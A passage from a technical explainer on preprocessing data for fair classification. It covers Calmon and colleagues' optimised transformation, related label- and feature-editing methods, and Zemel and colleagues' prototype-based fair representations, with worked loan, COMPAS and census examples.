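The third column gives the probability that a refused southerner in group 1 gains approval, and the fourth gives the same probability for a refused northerner. At a limit of 1/3, five approvals move from group 0 to group 1 in each region, and the loss is zero. But an approved southerner in group 0 is now seven times as likely to lose the approval as an approved northerner. As with Kamiran and Calders's relabelling, people whose outcomes are exceptions to the regional pattern are the most likely to have them changed.

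Calmon and colleagues also prove a result that an auditor can use to check the edited labels. If every group meets the target constraint, guessing people's groups from their labels can be at most 1 + ε times as accurate as always naming the largest group. In the solved case, guessing "group 0" for every approval and "group 1" for every refusal is right for 220 of the 400 applicants, or 55%. This is exactly 1.1 times the 50% accuracy of always naming one group.

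An owner may consider it unacceptable to withdraw anyone's approval and give such changes an infinite cost. Group 0's approval rate then stays at 60% or above, so the 50% target can't be met. Raising group 1's rate can still satisfy the pairwise constraint. Approvals alone would require a rate of about 54.5% for group 1, but the constraint on refusals is stricter. Group 0 has a refusal rate of 40%, so group 1's may be at most 44%, which means 112 approvals and 32 changed labels. The limit c must be at least 32/120, or about 0.27, and the loss is at least 0.08, more than twice the loss at the 1/12 limit. The edited data also have an overall approval rate of 58%, compared with 50% in the real data.

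### Editing the records of new people

A model trained on edited features needs edited features for new applicants too. The table cannot be applied to them directly, because its rows depend on a label that does not exist yet. The owner therefore averages over the possible labels, using the approval rates in the training data:

P(x′ | a, x) = Σ T(x′, y′ | a, x, y) · P(y | a, x), summed over y and y′

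If the table changes only labels, this step leaves new applicants' features unchanged. Otherwise, the owner must know each new applicant's group, which raises legal and practical questions.

Suppose the table moves group 0's approved northerners to the south with probability 0.2 and its refused northerners with probability 0.3, the highest values their limits permit. Group 0's northerners have an approval rate of 70%, so a new one moves with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. For someone the lender would have approved, this exceeds the 0.2 that the limit for approved people permits. Calmon and colleagues point out that the original limit still holds for new applicants if it is the same for both labels.

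The edited training data also differ from the new data. Of group 0's 150 northerners in the training data, an average of 84 approved and 31.5 refused applicants stay in the north, an approval rate of 72.7% before any label changes. Among new applicants, the draw cannot depend on the unknown outcome, so those who stay in the north still have a 70% approval rate. Region therefore predicts the outcome slightly better in the edited data than among new applicants, which can reduce accuracy. The constraint on average outcomes is unaffected, because the share of each group in each region is the same in both datasets.

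### When the model may not see the group

The discrimination constraint applies to the edited labels. A model that reproduces their probabilities will also satisfy it only if the model can use the group, or if the group adds no information about the label beyond the edited features. Among the 400 applicants, at the 1/12 limit, a model that uses both group and region gives the groups average scores of 55% and 45%, as intended. A model that uses only region gives northerners 66.25% and southerners 33.75%, so the group averages are about 58% and 42%, which is outside the tolerance.

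Relaxing the distortion limit to 1/3 reduces the loss to zero but removes the entire fairness benefit. Without the group column, the edited data have exactly the same distribution as the original data. A model that cannot see the group therefore learns what it would have learned with no editing, and the full 20-point gap between average scores returns.

Calmon and colleagues' remedy is to require that a person's new label depend on the original record only through the new features:

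T(x′, y′ | a, x, y) = P(y′ | x′) · P(x′ | a, x, y)

Both factors are unknown, so multiplying them makes the problem non-convex. For example, the condition w = u · v holds when all three numbers are 0 and when all three are 1, but not at the midpoint, where w is 0.5 and u · v is 0.25. A blend of permissible solutions may therefore not be permissible, and a solver can get stuck in a local minimum.

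They propose two ways round this. One is to fix P(y′ | x′) at its original values, here 70% for the north and 30% for the south, and solve only for the changes to features. For total variation, KL divergence and related measures, no other choice gives a lower loss, and the vendor can train on the original data. In the example, the owner moves 25 of group 0's 150 northerners to the south and 25 of group 1's 150 southerners to the north. Group 0 is then 62.5% northern, and its average score is 0.625 × 70% + 0.375 × 30% = 55%. Group 1's average is 45%, and the loss is zero. New applicants' features must be randomly changed in the same way, so one in six of group 0's northerners will be entered into the model as a southerner.

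The condition causes difficulty because it redraws every label. An approved northerner who stays in the north has a 30% chance of being changed to refused, and a refused one has a 70% chance of being changed to approved. Even if changing someone's region adds no distortion, everyone has at least a 30% chance of a changed label, so no distortion limit below 0.3 can be met. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the label probabilities may leave no solution.

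A milder condition would be enough to preserve the average scores. Both groups need only have the same approval rate at each value of the edited features. Once the owner fixes those rates at 70% and 30%, the condition is linear in the table's entries, so the problem becomes convex again. The owner can then move the same 25 people in each group and change the labels of only 10 of them.

In the other approach, the owner fixes the label probabilities and solves for the feature changes, then fixes the feature changes and solves for the label probabilities, and repeats. Each step is a convex problem and the loss never rises, but the process may end in a local minimum.

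### Average scores and yes-or-no decisions

Even when the model sees the group, the constraint covers only its average scores, and most lenders need a yes or a no. At the 1/12 limit, a model that sees both group and region learns these approval probabilities:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 64.2% | 72.5% |
| South | 27.5% | 35.8% |

If the lender approves everyone above one half, all northerners pass and all southerners fail. The approval rates are 75% for group 0 and 25% for group 1, the same as before editing. The gap between the groups is 10 points in the edited labels but 50 points in the decisions. *BiMi Sheets* notes that, for the version of the method in AIF360, an open-source fairness library, the guarantee applies to the dataset and not to the model's outcome.

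A threshold can also give a modest edit an excessive effect. In the version that never withdraws approvals, group 1 gains 32 approvals, and the loss is 0.08 whoever receives them. If every refused person in group 1 has the same chance of receiving one, the approval rate of the group's southerners rises to 48.7%, and a model that uses group membership as an input still refuses them all. If all 32 go to southerners, the rate rises to 51.3%, and the model approves everyone in group 1 but only 75% of group 0. With a distortion limit of 0.31, both edits are allowed and equally good by the method's own measure.

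Changing features affects decisions more reliably. After the owner moves 25 people in each group between regions, a lender who approves only northerners approves 62.5% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1. This 25-point gap is half the original, but still much larger than the 10-point gap between the average scores.

Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, who helped develop the method, later made this distinction explicit in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (2019). They distinguish mean score parity, which compares average scores, from thresholded score parity, which compares yes-or-no decisions. Their optimisation deals only with mean score parity. They assume that the vendor's model approximates the score the owner intended, or a thresholded version of it, and they note that an incompetent or malicious vendor would break this assumption. In the lender's case, even a competent vendor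 would bring back the gap by applying a threshold.

Wei and colleagues also argue that editing features as well as scores cannot improve the trade-off if the goals are stated in terms of average scores. For a model that sees only region, their approach would lower the northerners' score from 70% to 60% and raise the southerners' from 30% to 40%. The group averages are then 55% and 45%, and new applicants' records need no editing. They also avoid random labels by entering each person in the training data twice, once as approved and once as refused, with weights equal to the two probabilities. But a lender that approves applicants with scores above 50% would make the same decisions as before.

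Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, begin with the decisions. They show that the most accurate classifier under a parity constraint uses a different threshold for each group, and they work out how to resample the data so that an ordinary model with a cutoff of one half makes the same decisions. Like reweighing, their method adjusts the sizes of the four combinations of group and label, but it chooses them to balance the decisions. If a group's approvals have weight w₁ and its refusals w₀, a cutoff of one half on the weighted data is equivalent to this threshold on the original probabilities:

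w₀ / (w₀ + w₁)

To raise group 0's threshold to 70%, for example, its approvals must count 3/7 as much as its refusals. But all 150 of the group's northerners score exactly 70%, so a model with a fixed cutoff accepts all of them or none. Zeng and colleagues show that when many people share a score at the threshold, the best fair classifier has to randomise. Resampling is more promising for data with many features, because people's scores are more spread out.

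Another way to control decisions is to choose the model first. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, take a trained classifier as given and look for the random change to its inputs that minimises discrimination in its outputs, subject to a limit on errors. This problem is also convex, and it becomes a linear program when discrimination is measured by total variation. They also show that knowing the sensitive attribute can make the input changes much more effective. With the rule that approves northerners, an owner who knows each applicant's group can reach exact parity while 60% of decisions still agree with the records. An owner who sees only region can reach parity only by giving northerners and southerners the same chance of approval, which lowers agreement to 50%. But the data owner must know the vendor's model in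 advance and repeat the work whenever it changes.

### How many records the method needs

The solved case treats the 400 applicants as the whole population. In practice the owner estimates the probabilities from a sample of n records, and the table may do less well on new people. Calmon and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, the discrimination and the loss on fresh data exceed their values in the sample by no more than a constant multiple of:

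√( (m/n) · log(1 + n/m) + (1/n) · log(1/β) )

Here m is the number of possible combinations of group, features and label in a record. The distortion limits need no such allowance, since they depend only on the table. The early preprint left m inside the unstated constants. One of the NIPS referees called m the most important term, and the conference version gives it explicitly.

With two groups and two labels, m is 8 for one yes-or-no feature, 4,096 for ten, and more than 4 million for twenty. To keep the error constant, the number of records must grow almost in proportion to m, and therefore exponentially with the number of features. The referee concluded that the method is not learnable in the formal sense.

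The constants in the preprint's proof are also large. Even for the lender's eight types, they imply that about 117,000 records are needed to be 95% sure that sampling error changes the constrained ratios by no more than about 10%. This is certainly pessimistic. For a table fixed in advance, the standard error of an approval rate among 200 people would be only about 3.5 percentage points. But the solver chooses the table using the same sample, so it can fit chance patterns, which are more common when many types have only a few members. A type that never occurs in the sample affects neither the objective nor the group rates, so the solver can fill its row with anything the distortion limit allows, and if a person of that type later applies, their record is edited with no evidence to support the change.

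The size of the table is a further obstacle. With ten yes-or-no features, it has 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns, about 8.4 million entries. With twenty, it has nearly 9 trillion entries. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019) note in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* that the running time is at least the number of possible records, about 100 billion in the larger version of the COMPAS data they use. Wei and colleagues had computational problems with the method and could compare it with their own only on reduced sets of features.

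An owner therefore has to work with few features and broad categories. In a description of their software, Calmon and colleagues advise keeping the number of categories in each attribute low, and their experiments on COMPAS and Adult use only two or three features besides the sensitive attributes. They also suggest merging similar records into clusters. Either way, the model loses detail that might have improved its predictions. The owner cannot restore that detail by adding the omitted columns back after the edit, because the vendor would receive them unedited and they could act as proxies for the group.

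## The transformation on criminal-justice and income data, and its successors

Calmon and colleagues tried the optimised transformation on records of US defendants and on census records. In their 2017 preprint, they examined only how the data change. In the conference version, they also trained classifiers on the transformed data and compared them with other methods. The two versions use different settings, so results from one do not apply to the other.

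| Setting | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: records | About 5,000 | 7,214 |
| Defendants: sensitive attribute | Race and sex jointly | Race |
| Defendants: tolerance | 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Defendants: distortion limit | 0.5 | 0.4 (Black), 0.3 (white) |
| Census: sensitive attribute | Race and sex jointly | Sex |
| Census: tolerance | 0.15 | 0.05 and 0.1 |

### Recorded reoffending in the preprint

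The news organisation ProPublica published the defendant data after investigating COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. Calmon and colleagues used the records of who reoffended rather than the scores. They kept three features: age (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), prior crimes (none, one to three, more than three) and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. A label of 1 means the person reoffended, so 1 is the unfavourable outcome here, unlike in the loan example.

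Moving someone to the next category of age or prior crimes had a penalty of 1, and changing the charge or removing a recorded reoffence had a penalty of 2. A penalty of 10,000 effectively banned moving someone more than one category in age or prior crimes, or turning a non-reoffender into a reoffender. The total distortion was the sum of the squared penalties for the features. Calmon and colleagues chose the penalty values for demonstration and justified the bans on grounds of individual fairness.

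| Group | Recorded reoffending before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The figure of 40.4% follows from the constraints. The ban kept white women's rate from rising above 36.7%, and a tolerance of 0.1 allows every other group at most 1.1 times that rate, which is 40.4%. To bring the men's rates down to that limit, the transformation had to remove the label from about 32% of the Black men recorded as reoffending, compared with 6% of the white men.

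The stated penalties do not quite fit this result. If the penalty for removing a reoffence label is 2, a distortion limit of 0.5 allows at most a quarter of reoffenders to lose the label, so Black men's rate could fall no lower than 44.5%. A penalty of 1 would fit, so the experiment probably used that.

Calmon and colleagues also varied the tolerance while holding the distortion limit at 0.25, half its value in the main run. Below a tolerance of about 0.2, the problem had no solution. Above about 0.59, the original data already met the constraint, so the optimal transformation left the data unchanged. The removal cost of 1 also explains the lower threshold, because Black men's rate could fall no lower than 44.5%, which is 1.21 times the rate for white women.

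For young Black men recorded as reoffending, the transformation most often removed the reoffence. Its next most common change was to move the person from the under-25 category to the middle one. It made the same changes for young white men recorded as reoffending, but with lower probabilities. The age changes also raised recorded reoffending among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes, because they moved records of other reoffenders into that category, even though no label could change from 0 to 1. A model trained on the edited data could therefore rate such men as riskier than before.

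### Income in the preprint

For the Adult census records, Calmon and colleagues used age in decades and years of education as the features, and the overall share of people earning over $50,000 as the target. That share is about 24%, so with a tolerance of 0.15, roughly 20% to 28% of the people in each combination of race and sex must be high earners after editing.

The constraints on the transformation limited the probability of each kind of change rather than the average distortion. The transformation could lower a person's income label with a probability of at most 10% and change their age by a decade with a probability of at most 5%. It could not change age by more than a decade, reduce education, or increase education by more than a year. Raising the income label alone counted as no distortion.

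The share of high earners rose most among well-educated older women and among younger women with only eight years of education. Men's shares fell by much smaller amounts. Minorities as a whole gained less than women did, partly because that group includes men. The loss, measured as twice the total variation, was only 0.014. Many records may still have changed, because women's gains and men's losses can cancel out.

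### Classifiers trained on the edited data

For the conference version, Calmon and colleagues trained logistic regression and random forests on the edited records, with the sensitive attribute as an input. In fivefold cross-validation, they also randomly edited the features of the test records and compared the predictions with the real labels. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random person with label 1 above a random person with label 0.

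They compared the results with those from unedited data, data without the sensitive attribute, and learned fair representations. Zemel and colleagues proposed this last method in 2013. It replaces each person's features with measures of how closely the person resembles each of a set of learned prototypes.

The two classifiers behaved similarly. On COMPAS, dropping race reduced discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy, but much discrimination remained because the other features correlate with race. The prototypes reduced it further and still predicted well. The optimised transformation brought discrimination close to the chosen tolerances, but lost more accuracy than the prototypes did. Calmon and colleagues suggest that the prototype method has more freedom because it can search over new representations, while theirs must keep the original categories and stay within the distortion limits.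 Relaxing those limits could recover some accuracy.

Dropping the sex variable from Adult reduced discrimination much more than dropping race from COMPAS had. The transformation brought discrimination closer to the tolerances, again with some loss of accuracy. The prototypes made only a small difference at their recommended settings, and other settings achieved low discrimination only with a large loss of accuracy.

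Calmon and colleagues do not claim that their method outperforms Zemel and colleagues' prototype method, and their comparison would not support that claim. They had to write their own version of the prototype method because no code was available, and they gave it 31 yes-or-no features instead of 103. They also measured discrimination by the ratio of the groups' rates, while Zemel and colleagues had used the difference. The clearest advantage they report is that one parameter directly controls how much discrimination is permitted.

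Their measure of discrimination averages the classifier's outputs within each group. If these outputs were probabilities, as the use of AUC suggests, the results describe average scores rather than yes-or-no decisions.

### Editing records that are true

One objection to the COMPAS result is that it depends on false records. If police rearrested a man for a crime he committed, it is wrong to label him as not having reoffended. A model trained on many such labels will underestimate the risk posed by similar people, and a court that relies on it may release someone it would otherwise have detained. Calmon and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the method is technically feasible and decline to comment on the social questions.

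A defender of the method can reply that the original labels are also unreliable, because they record arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. Some theory supports correcting such data. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Blum and Stangl, who deliberately added bias to unbiased data. Under certain conditions, the best classifier satisfying a fairness constraint on the biased data was also the best classifier on the original data.

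The objection assumes that rearrest measures reoffending about equally well in every group, while the reply assumes that true rates of reoffending are closer together than the recorded ones. Even if they are, the transformation may move the labels in the wrong direction. Suppose that Black and white men reoffend equally often, and that police catch every Black reoffender but miss some white ones. The true rate is then 59.3% for both groups, and all the errors are in the white men's records. The transformation would make the groups equal by lowering both rates to 40.4%, which would make some correct labels wrong without fixing any of the errors.

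The edit would be closer to a correction if about a third of the Black men's recorded reoffences came from arrests of people who had committed no crime. Judging which situation is nearer the truth would take evidence about policing from outside the dataset. Even then, the method chooses which records to change at random, so it would not single out the mistaken arrests. The ban on adding reoffences protects people from being falsely recorded as reoffenders, but it also prevents the method from correcting records where the police missed a crime.

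Bias in arrests also does not justify changing people's ages, but the transformation records some men under 25 as middle-aged. It makes the same change to new defendants before the model scores them. However, if the labels are biased, the measured loss of accuracy is also unreliable, because Calmon and colleagues tested their classifiers against those same labels.

The case for editing labels is different when they record something other than a person's conduct. An income above $50,000 is a fact about a person, and changing it makes sense only if the model will be used for something other than predicting income. Calmon and colleagues suggest treating the Adult data as a simplified stand-in for credit approvals. If the label is a past decision, such as a refused loan, changing it to "approved" can be a proposal for how to treat similar applicants in future. Editing is easiest to defend here,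 as long as nobody presents the edited data as a historical record.

### Many features and continuous values

The table of probabilities becomes unmanageable with many features. Celis and colleagues instead learn a maximum-entropy distribution, which is the distribution closest in KL divergence to a chosen starting point among those that match a given set of averages. Its number of parameters grows with the number of features rather than the number of possible records, so the method can handle much larger problems. The data owner then draws synthetic records from this distribution. Because a synthetic record has no original to compare it with, there is no distortion limit for each person.

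Methods based on optimal transport do not require the owner to sort continuous features into bands. Optimal transport is the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) places Feldman and colleagues' repair among these methods, along with a 2019 method by Gordaliza and colleagues. Both move the groups' features to an intermediate distribution. FairWASP, a later method by Xiong and colleagues, uses optimal transport differently. It deletes or duplicates whole records, without changing their content, to equalise outcomes while keeping the dataset close to the original. Sharma and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a large mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

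### Fairness after the cut-off

FairRR, a 2024 method by Zeng, Ward and Cheng, changes only labels, but chooses the changes to control yes-or-no decisions. If a person's original probability of approval is η, and the owner withdraws approvals with probability w and grants new ones with probability g, the probability in the edited data is:

(1 − w) · η + g · (1 − η)

A vendor's cut-off of 1/2 on this probability is equivalent to a cut-off of (1/2 − g)/(1 − g − w) on the original one. Withdrawing two in seven of a group's approvals and granting no new ones therefore raises that group's cut-off from 50% to 70%. New applicants' features need no editing. The method depends on the vendor's model learning these probabilities well, which may explain why the method performed unevenly in tests by Sohn and colleagues. It worked well with boosted trees and a kernel-based linear model, but failed badly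 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which responds strongly to individual random labels. The method also handles only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome.

Sharma and colleagues look for data on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it is exactly fair, however wrong approvals are weighted against wrong refusals. Changing this weighting changes the best cut-off on the predicted probability, so the definition requires fairness at every cut-off.

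For one normally distributed feature, let μ(y, a) and σ(y, a) be the mean and standard deviation among people with label y in group a, and q(y, a) their share of the population. The distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if each of these three quantities is the same in both groups:

(μ(1, a) − μ(0, a)) / σ(1, a)

σ(1, a) / σ(0, a)

q(1, a) / q(0, a)

The third condition requires equal base rates, which Kamiran and Calders's reweighing already achieves. The first two require the feature to separate good and bad prospects equally well in each group, but its values can differ between groups.

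For example, suppose half of each group repays its loans. In group 0, repayers have an average score of 70 and defaulters 50, with a standard deviation of 10. In group 1, the averages are 40 and 30, with a standard deviation of 5. The best cut-offs are 60 for group 0 and 35 for group 1. With these, the classifier approves 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters in both groups, so parity and equalised odds hold as well. But the classifier must know each applicant's group, because a single cut-off of 45 would approve 99% of group 0's repayers and only 16% of group 1's.

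Sharma and colleagues find the nearest ideal distribution by minimising the KL divergence from the original. The problem is convex if they change only the disadvantaged group. Changing both groups makes it non-convex, but with one feature they can still solve it by searching over the ratio of the groups' standard deviations.

The classifier is exactly fair on the ideal distribution, but real applicants still follow the original one. According to Sharma and colleagues, if the KL divergence between the two distributions is K, the classifier's error rates on them differ by at most √(2K), and its gap in true positive rates between groups on the original data is at most √(8K). Even when K is 0.01, these bounds allow a 14-point difference in error rates and a 28-point gap in true positive rates, measured in percentage points. The second bound can also fail for very small groups, because its proof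 does not account for the group's share of the population.

They tested the idea on short biographies labelled by profession and gender, which the language model Llama-2 7B had converted into lists of numbers. A classifier then predicted each person's profession. Their adjustment reduced the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, and for many professions it matched or beat two earlier adjustments. All the methods were about 77% to 79% accurate. The experiment makes the simplifying assumption that the numbers are normally distributed and vary independently of one another.

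### Fitting the edit to one task

Sohn and colleagues argue that making all the features independent of the group removes more information than necessary. They measure dependence by ρ, the highest correlation between any function of one quantity and any function of the other. A prediction is a function of the features, so its ρ with the group can't exceed theirs. For instance, if height reveals sex but has no bearing on loan repayment, it can stay in the data without making repayment predictions unfair. But this doesn't protect against unfair predictions if a vendor uses the same data to predict something else.

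Their method trains a neural network that edits the data together with a model h that predicts the label from the edited features, without seeing the group. With X̃ and Ỹ as the edited features and label, and ℓ as the prediction loss, the editor minimises:

E[ℓ(Ỹ, h(X̃))] + λ · ρ(h(X̃), A)

The parameter λ sets the weight given to fairness, and separate limits control how much the features and labels may change. These limits apply to the average change across everyone, so unlike Calmon and colleagues' distortion limits, they do not protect rare types of people.

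The vendor may use a different model from the owner's h. Sohn and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, the vendor's predictions also become fairer. If the vendor's model originally had a ρ of 0.3 with the group and the owner's model becomes perfectly fair, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the two models' predictions have a ρ above 0.955 with each other, even with every other error term at zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

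Sohn and colleagues tested five types of vendor model on Adult and on two census-based tasks with disability as the sensitive attribute. Their method generally balanced fairness and accuracy slightly better than reweighing, FairRR and two methods that generate or blend records. The hardest task was predicting who has public health insurance. The table gives the results when only features could change. Its last row shows how much a parity score varied across the five models. The score adds up each group's relative difference from the overall rate of positive decisions. On unedited data, it was 1.073 for the neural network and 0.937 for the random forest.

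| Measure | Unedited | Feature limit 0.01 | Feature limit 0.05 | Feature limit 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, AUC | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.674 | 0.658 |
| Random forest, AUC | 0.727 | 0.731 | 0.706 | 0.678 |
| Standard deviation of parity score | – | 0.287 | 0.292 | 0.128 |

When the transformation could also change labels, the AUC ranged from 0.748 to 0.816 and the five models differed less in fairness. But these AUCs measure how well the models predicted the edited labels, so they are not evidence of better predictions about real people.

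A test on face photographs shows why it helps to retrain the owner's model during editing. The task was to recognise blond hair equally well in men and women, and the vendor used a smaller neural network than the owner. With the larger of two feature limits, the vendor's score for unequal error rates fell from 0.342 to 0.111, while its AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.971. FAAP, an earlier method that fits its edits to a fixed model, improved the owner's score by 0.160 but did not improve the vendor's.

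In a related test on recognising smiles, the editor made men's faces smile more and women's less. The owner's model predicted a smile for 39.7% of men and 53.1% of women before the editing, and for 42.7% and 51.1% afterwards. The labels stayed the same, so the gap narrowed because the photographs became less faithful.

The vendor must also pass every new record through the editor, which requires the person's group as an input. Where the owner can control training directly, Sohn and colleagues found that in-processing balanced fairness and accuracy slightly better than their own method.

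## Learning fair representations with prototypes

The methods so far leave each person with a record in the original columns. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced the prototype method that Calmon and colleagues later compared with their own. It replaces the columns with a person's similarity to each prototype, and training pushes these similarities towards the same average in both groups. Zemel and colleagues claimed that any classification algorithm becomes fair when applied to the encoded data, but this holds only for some ways of publishing and using the encoding.

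### The data owner and the vendor

Dwork and colleagues introduced the separation between a data owner and a vendor. They describe an advertising network that used people's browsing, location and shopping to sort them into 66 categories, such as "White Picket Fences". Capital One then used the category to decide which credit card to offer. The network is the data owner, which the public has to trust, and Capital One is the vendor. Pitassi and Zemel's (2019) lecture slides, *Approaches to Fair Classification*, call the vendor "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable". The owner therefore has to deal with fairness before the vendor receives anything.

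Dwork and colleagues assign people to categories at random, with similar people having similar chances of each category. If a vendor sees only the category drawn for each person, then whatever rule the vendor applies, two people's chances of a given decision differ by no more than the distance between them. If the two groups also have the same chances of each category, they have the same chances of each decision, so the vendor's decisions satisfy parity as well.

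This scheme left two gaps. Someone has to supply a measure of the distance between people, and the scheme gives probabilities only for people in the dataset, with no rule for anyone added later.

Zemel and colleagues fill the second gap completely, because their encoder is a formula that works for any set of features. They call their answer to the first only a step, and it is a rather small one. Their method learns how much each feature should count towards the distance, but it chooses these weights to improve parity, reconstruction and prediction, without anyone having to decide whether the people it places close together deserve similar treatment. The training also sets no firm limit on how differently the method may treat similar people.

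### How the encoder works

The owner chooses a number of prototypes, K. Each prototype vₖ is a point in the same space as the features, so it resembles the record of an invented person. The distance from person x to prototype vₖ is:

d(x, vₖ) = Σ αᵢ (xᵢ − vₖᵢ)², summed over the features i

The weight αᵢ determines how much feature i counts. A softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, then gives person n a weight on each prototype:

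Mₙₖ = exp(−d(xₙ, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(xₙ, vⱼ))

The nearest prototype gets the largest weight. We can read the weights as the probabilities of assigning the person to each prototype.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The parity loss compares the groups' average weights, where M̄ₖ(a) is the average weight on prototype k in group a:

L_z = Σ |M̄ₖ(0) − M̄ₖ(1)|, summed over the prototypes k

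The reconstruction loss L_x is the squared difference between each person's features and a blend of the prototypes in proportion to the person's weights. It rewards the encoder for keeping information about the person. The prediction loss L_y penalises wrong predictions of the label. Each prototype has a number wₖ between 0 and 1, which serves as its approval probability, and the prediction for person n is:

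ŷₙ = Σ Mₙₖ wₖ, summed over the prototypes k

With λ for the importance of each loss, the full objective is:

minimise λ_z L_z + λ_x L_x + λ_y L_y

The optimiser adjusts the prototypes, the approval probabilities and the feature weights together. If parity were the only goal, it could give everyone the same weights over the prototypes, so the other two losses are needed to make the encoding useful. In the paper's formulas, those two losses are sums over everyone in the dataset, while the parity loss can never exceed 2. Parity would then hardly matter in a large dataset, so the experiments presumably used averages.

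Zemel and colleagues also let each group have its own feature weights. In their example of university admissions, good grades in economics might predict success in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another. When they compared the weights for men and women on the Adult data, "never married" was the top-ranked feature, and it counted for more among women. Because the weights depend on the group, the owner must know the group of every new person, although the vendor does not need to.

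The example of the 400 loan applicants shows why separate weights for each group can be necessary. With south coded as 0 and north as 1, two people from the same region get the same encoding if both groups have the same feature weight. Group 0 has more northerners, so the groups' average encodings can match only if northerners and southerners also get the same encoding, which would make the encoding useless.

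With separate feature weights, the owner can do better. Put prototype P at 1 and prototype Q at −1, so that northerners are at P and southerners are halfway between the two. A feature weight of 0.10 for group 0 and 0.35 for group 1 gives:

| Group and region | Applicants | Weight on P | Weight on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, north | 150 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Group 0, south | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group 1, north | 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
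| Group 1, south | 150 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average weight on P is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575 in group 0 and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 in group 1, so the parity loss is zero.

### What equal averages guarantee

Zemel and colleagues prove that equal average weights lead to equal average predictions. The average prediction in group a is the average of Σ Mₙₖ wₖ over the people in the group. Since wₖ is the same for everyone, we can average the weights first and multiply afterwards:

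average of ŷ in group a = Σ M̄ₖ(a) wₖ, summed over the prototypes k

If M̄ₖ(0) = M̄ₖ(1) for every prototype, both groups have the same average prediction. If these prototype averages differ slightly, the gap between the groups' average predictions is at most half the parity loss. In the loan example, if P has an approval probability of 1 and Q has 0, the average prediction is 57.5% in both groups.

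The proof depends on the prediction being a weighted sum, so it fails, like Calmon and colleagues' guarantee, when a lender applies a cut-off to each person's score. Suppose everyone in one group has a weight of 0.6 on a prototype, while half of the other group has 1.0 and the other half 0.2. The average is 0.6 in both groups. But a lender who approves everyone with a weight above 0.5 accepts 100% of the first group and 50% of the second. (A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1.0, but it can come as close as we like.)

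The encoding of the 400 applicants has the same problem. A lender who approves anyone with a weight on P above 0.5 approves every northerner and no southerner, which brings back the 50-point gap. A malicious lender can create a larger gap, because among northerners a weight of 0.6 always means group 0 and a weight of 0.8 always means group 1. By approving only people with a weight of 0.6, the lender approves 75% of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Guessing a person's group from region alone has a balanced error rate of 25% at best, while guessing from these weights lowers it to 12.5%. The encoder has made the group easier to guess while bringing its own measure of unfairness to zero. The separate feature weights that made the encoding useful also reveal which group each northerner belongs to.

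*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015), co-written by Swersky and Zemel, who had both worked on the original method, points out this weakness. The parity penalty can be satisfied while information still leaks through differences in how the weights are spread around the average. On Adult, a copy of the prototype method with 50 prototypes had the best combination of accuracy and low discrimination in the paper's comparison, but a random forest could still recover the sensitive attribute from the representation.

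Researchers still use penalties on average assignments. *Multi-View Fair Clustering Guided by Cross-View Sensitive Information Discrepancy* (2026) uses one to divide people into clusters with a similar mix of groups. In *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that their penalty equals the true fairness gap when every person belongs wholly to one cluster. Their theorem does not cover people whose membership is split between clusters, the case where the averages can be misleading.

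### Publishing a drawn prototype

The owner can close the gap by giving the vendor only one prototype for each person instead of the weights. The owner draws this prototype at random, using the person's weights as probabilities. In the loan example, each applicant's record becomes a single letter, P or Q, and 57.5% of each group receives a P.

Suppose the vendor approves people who have prototype k with probability h(k), which may be 0 or 1. The approval rate in group a is then:

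Σ M̄ₖ(a) h(k), summed over the prototypes k

This is the same sum as in the proof, with the vendor's rule in place of the approval probabilities. Equal averages therefore guarantee parity for every rule, including cut-offs and rules that a malicious vendor designs. If the averages differ slightly, any rule's parity gap is at most half the parity loss.

A lender who approves everyone with a P is less accurate, agreeing with the records for about 53% of the 400 applicants, compared with 70% for the lender who applies a cut-off to the weights. The encoding causes part of this loss, since Johndrow and Lum's random repair of the region achieves parity on average with 60% agreement. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) proves that a suitable random representation loses no accuracy compared with the best fair classifier on the original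 data, but the construction assumes that the owner knows the full distribution of the data. Agarwal and Deshpande describe the method of Zemel and colleagues as a heuristic with no provable guarantee of accuracy or fairness.

A drawn prototype also carries little information for other tasks. With ten prototypes, the vendor learns only which of ten categories each person fell into. As with the earlier random edits, luck affects the outcome, and Agarwal and Deshpande mention that randomised decisions can differ when the same person is assessed again. The owner can avoid this inconsistency by drawing once and storing the result. This also prevents a vendor from obtaining many draws for the same person and using them to estimate the person's weights.

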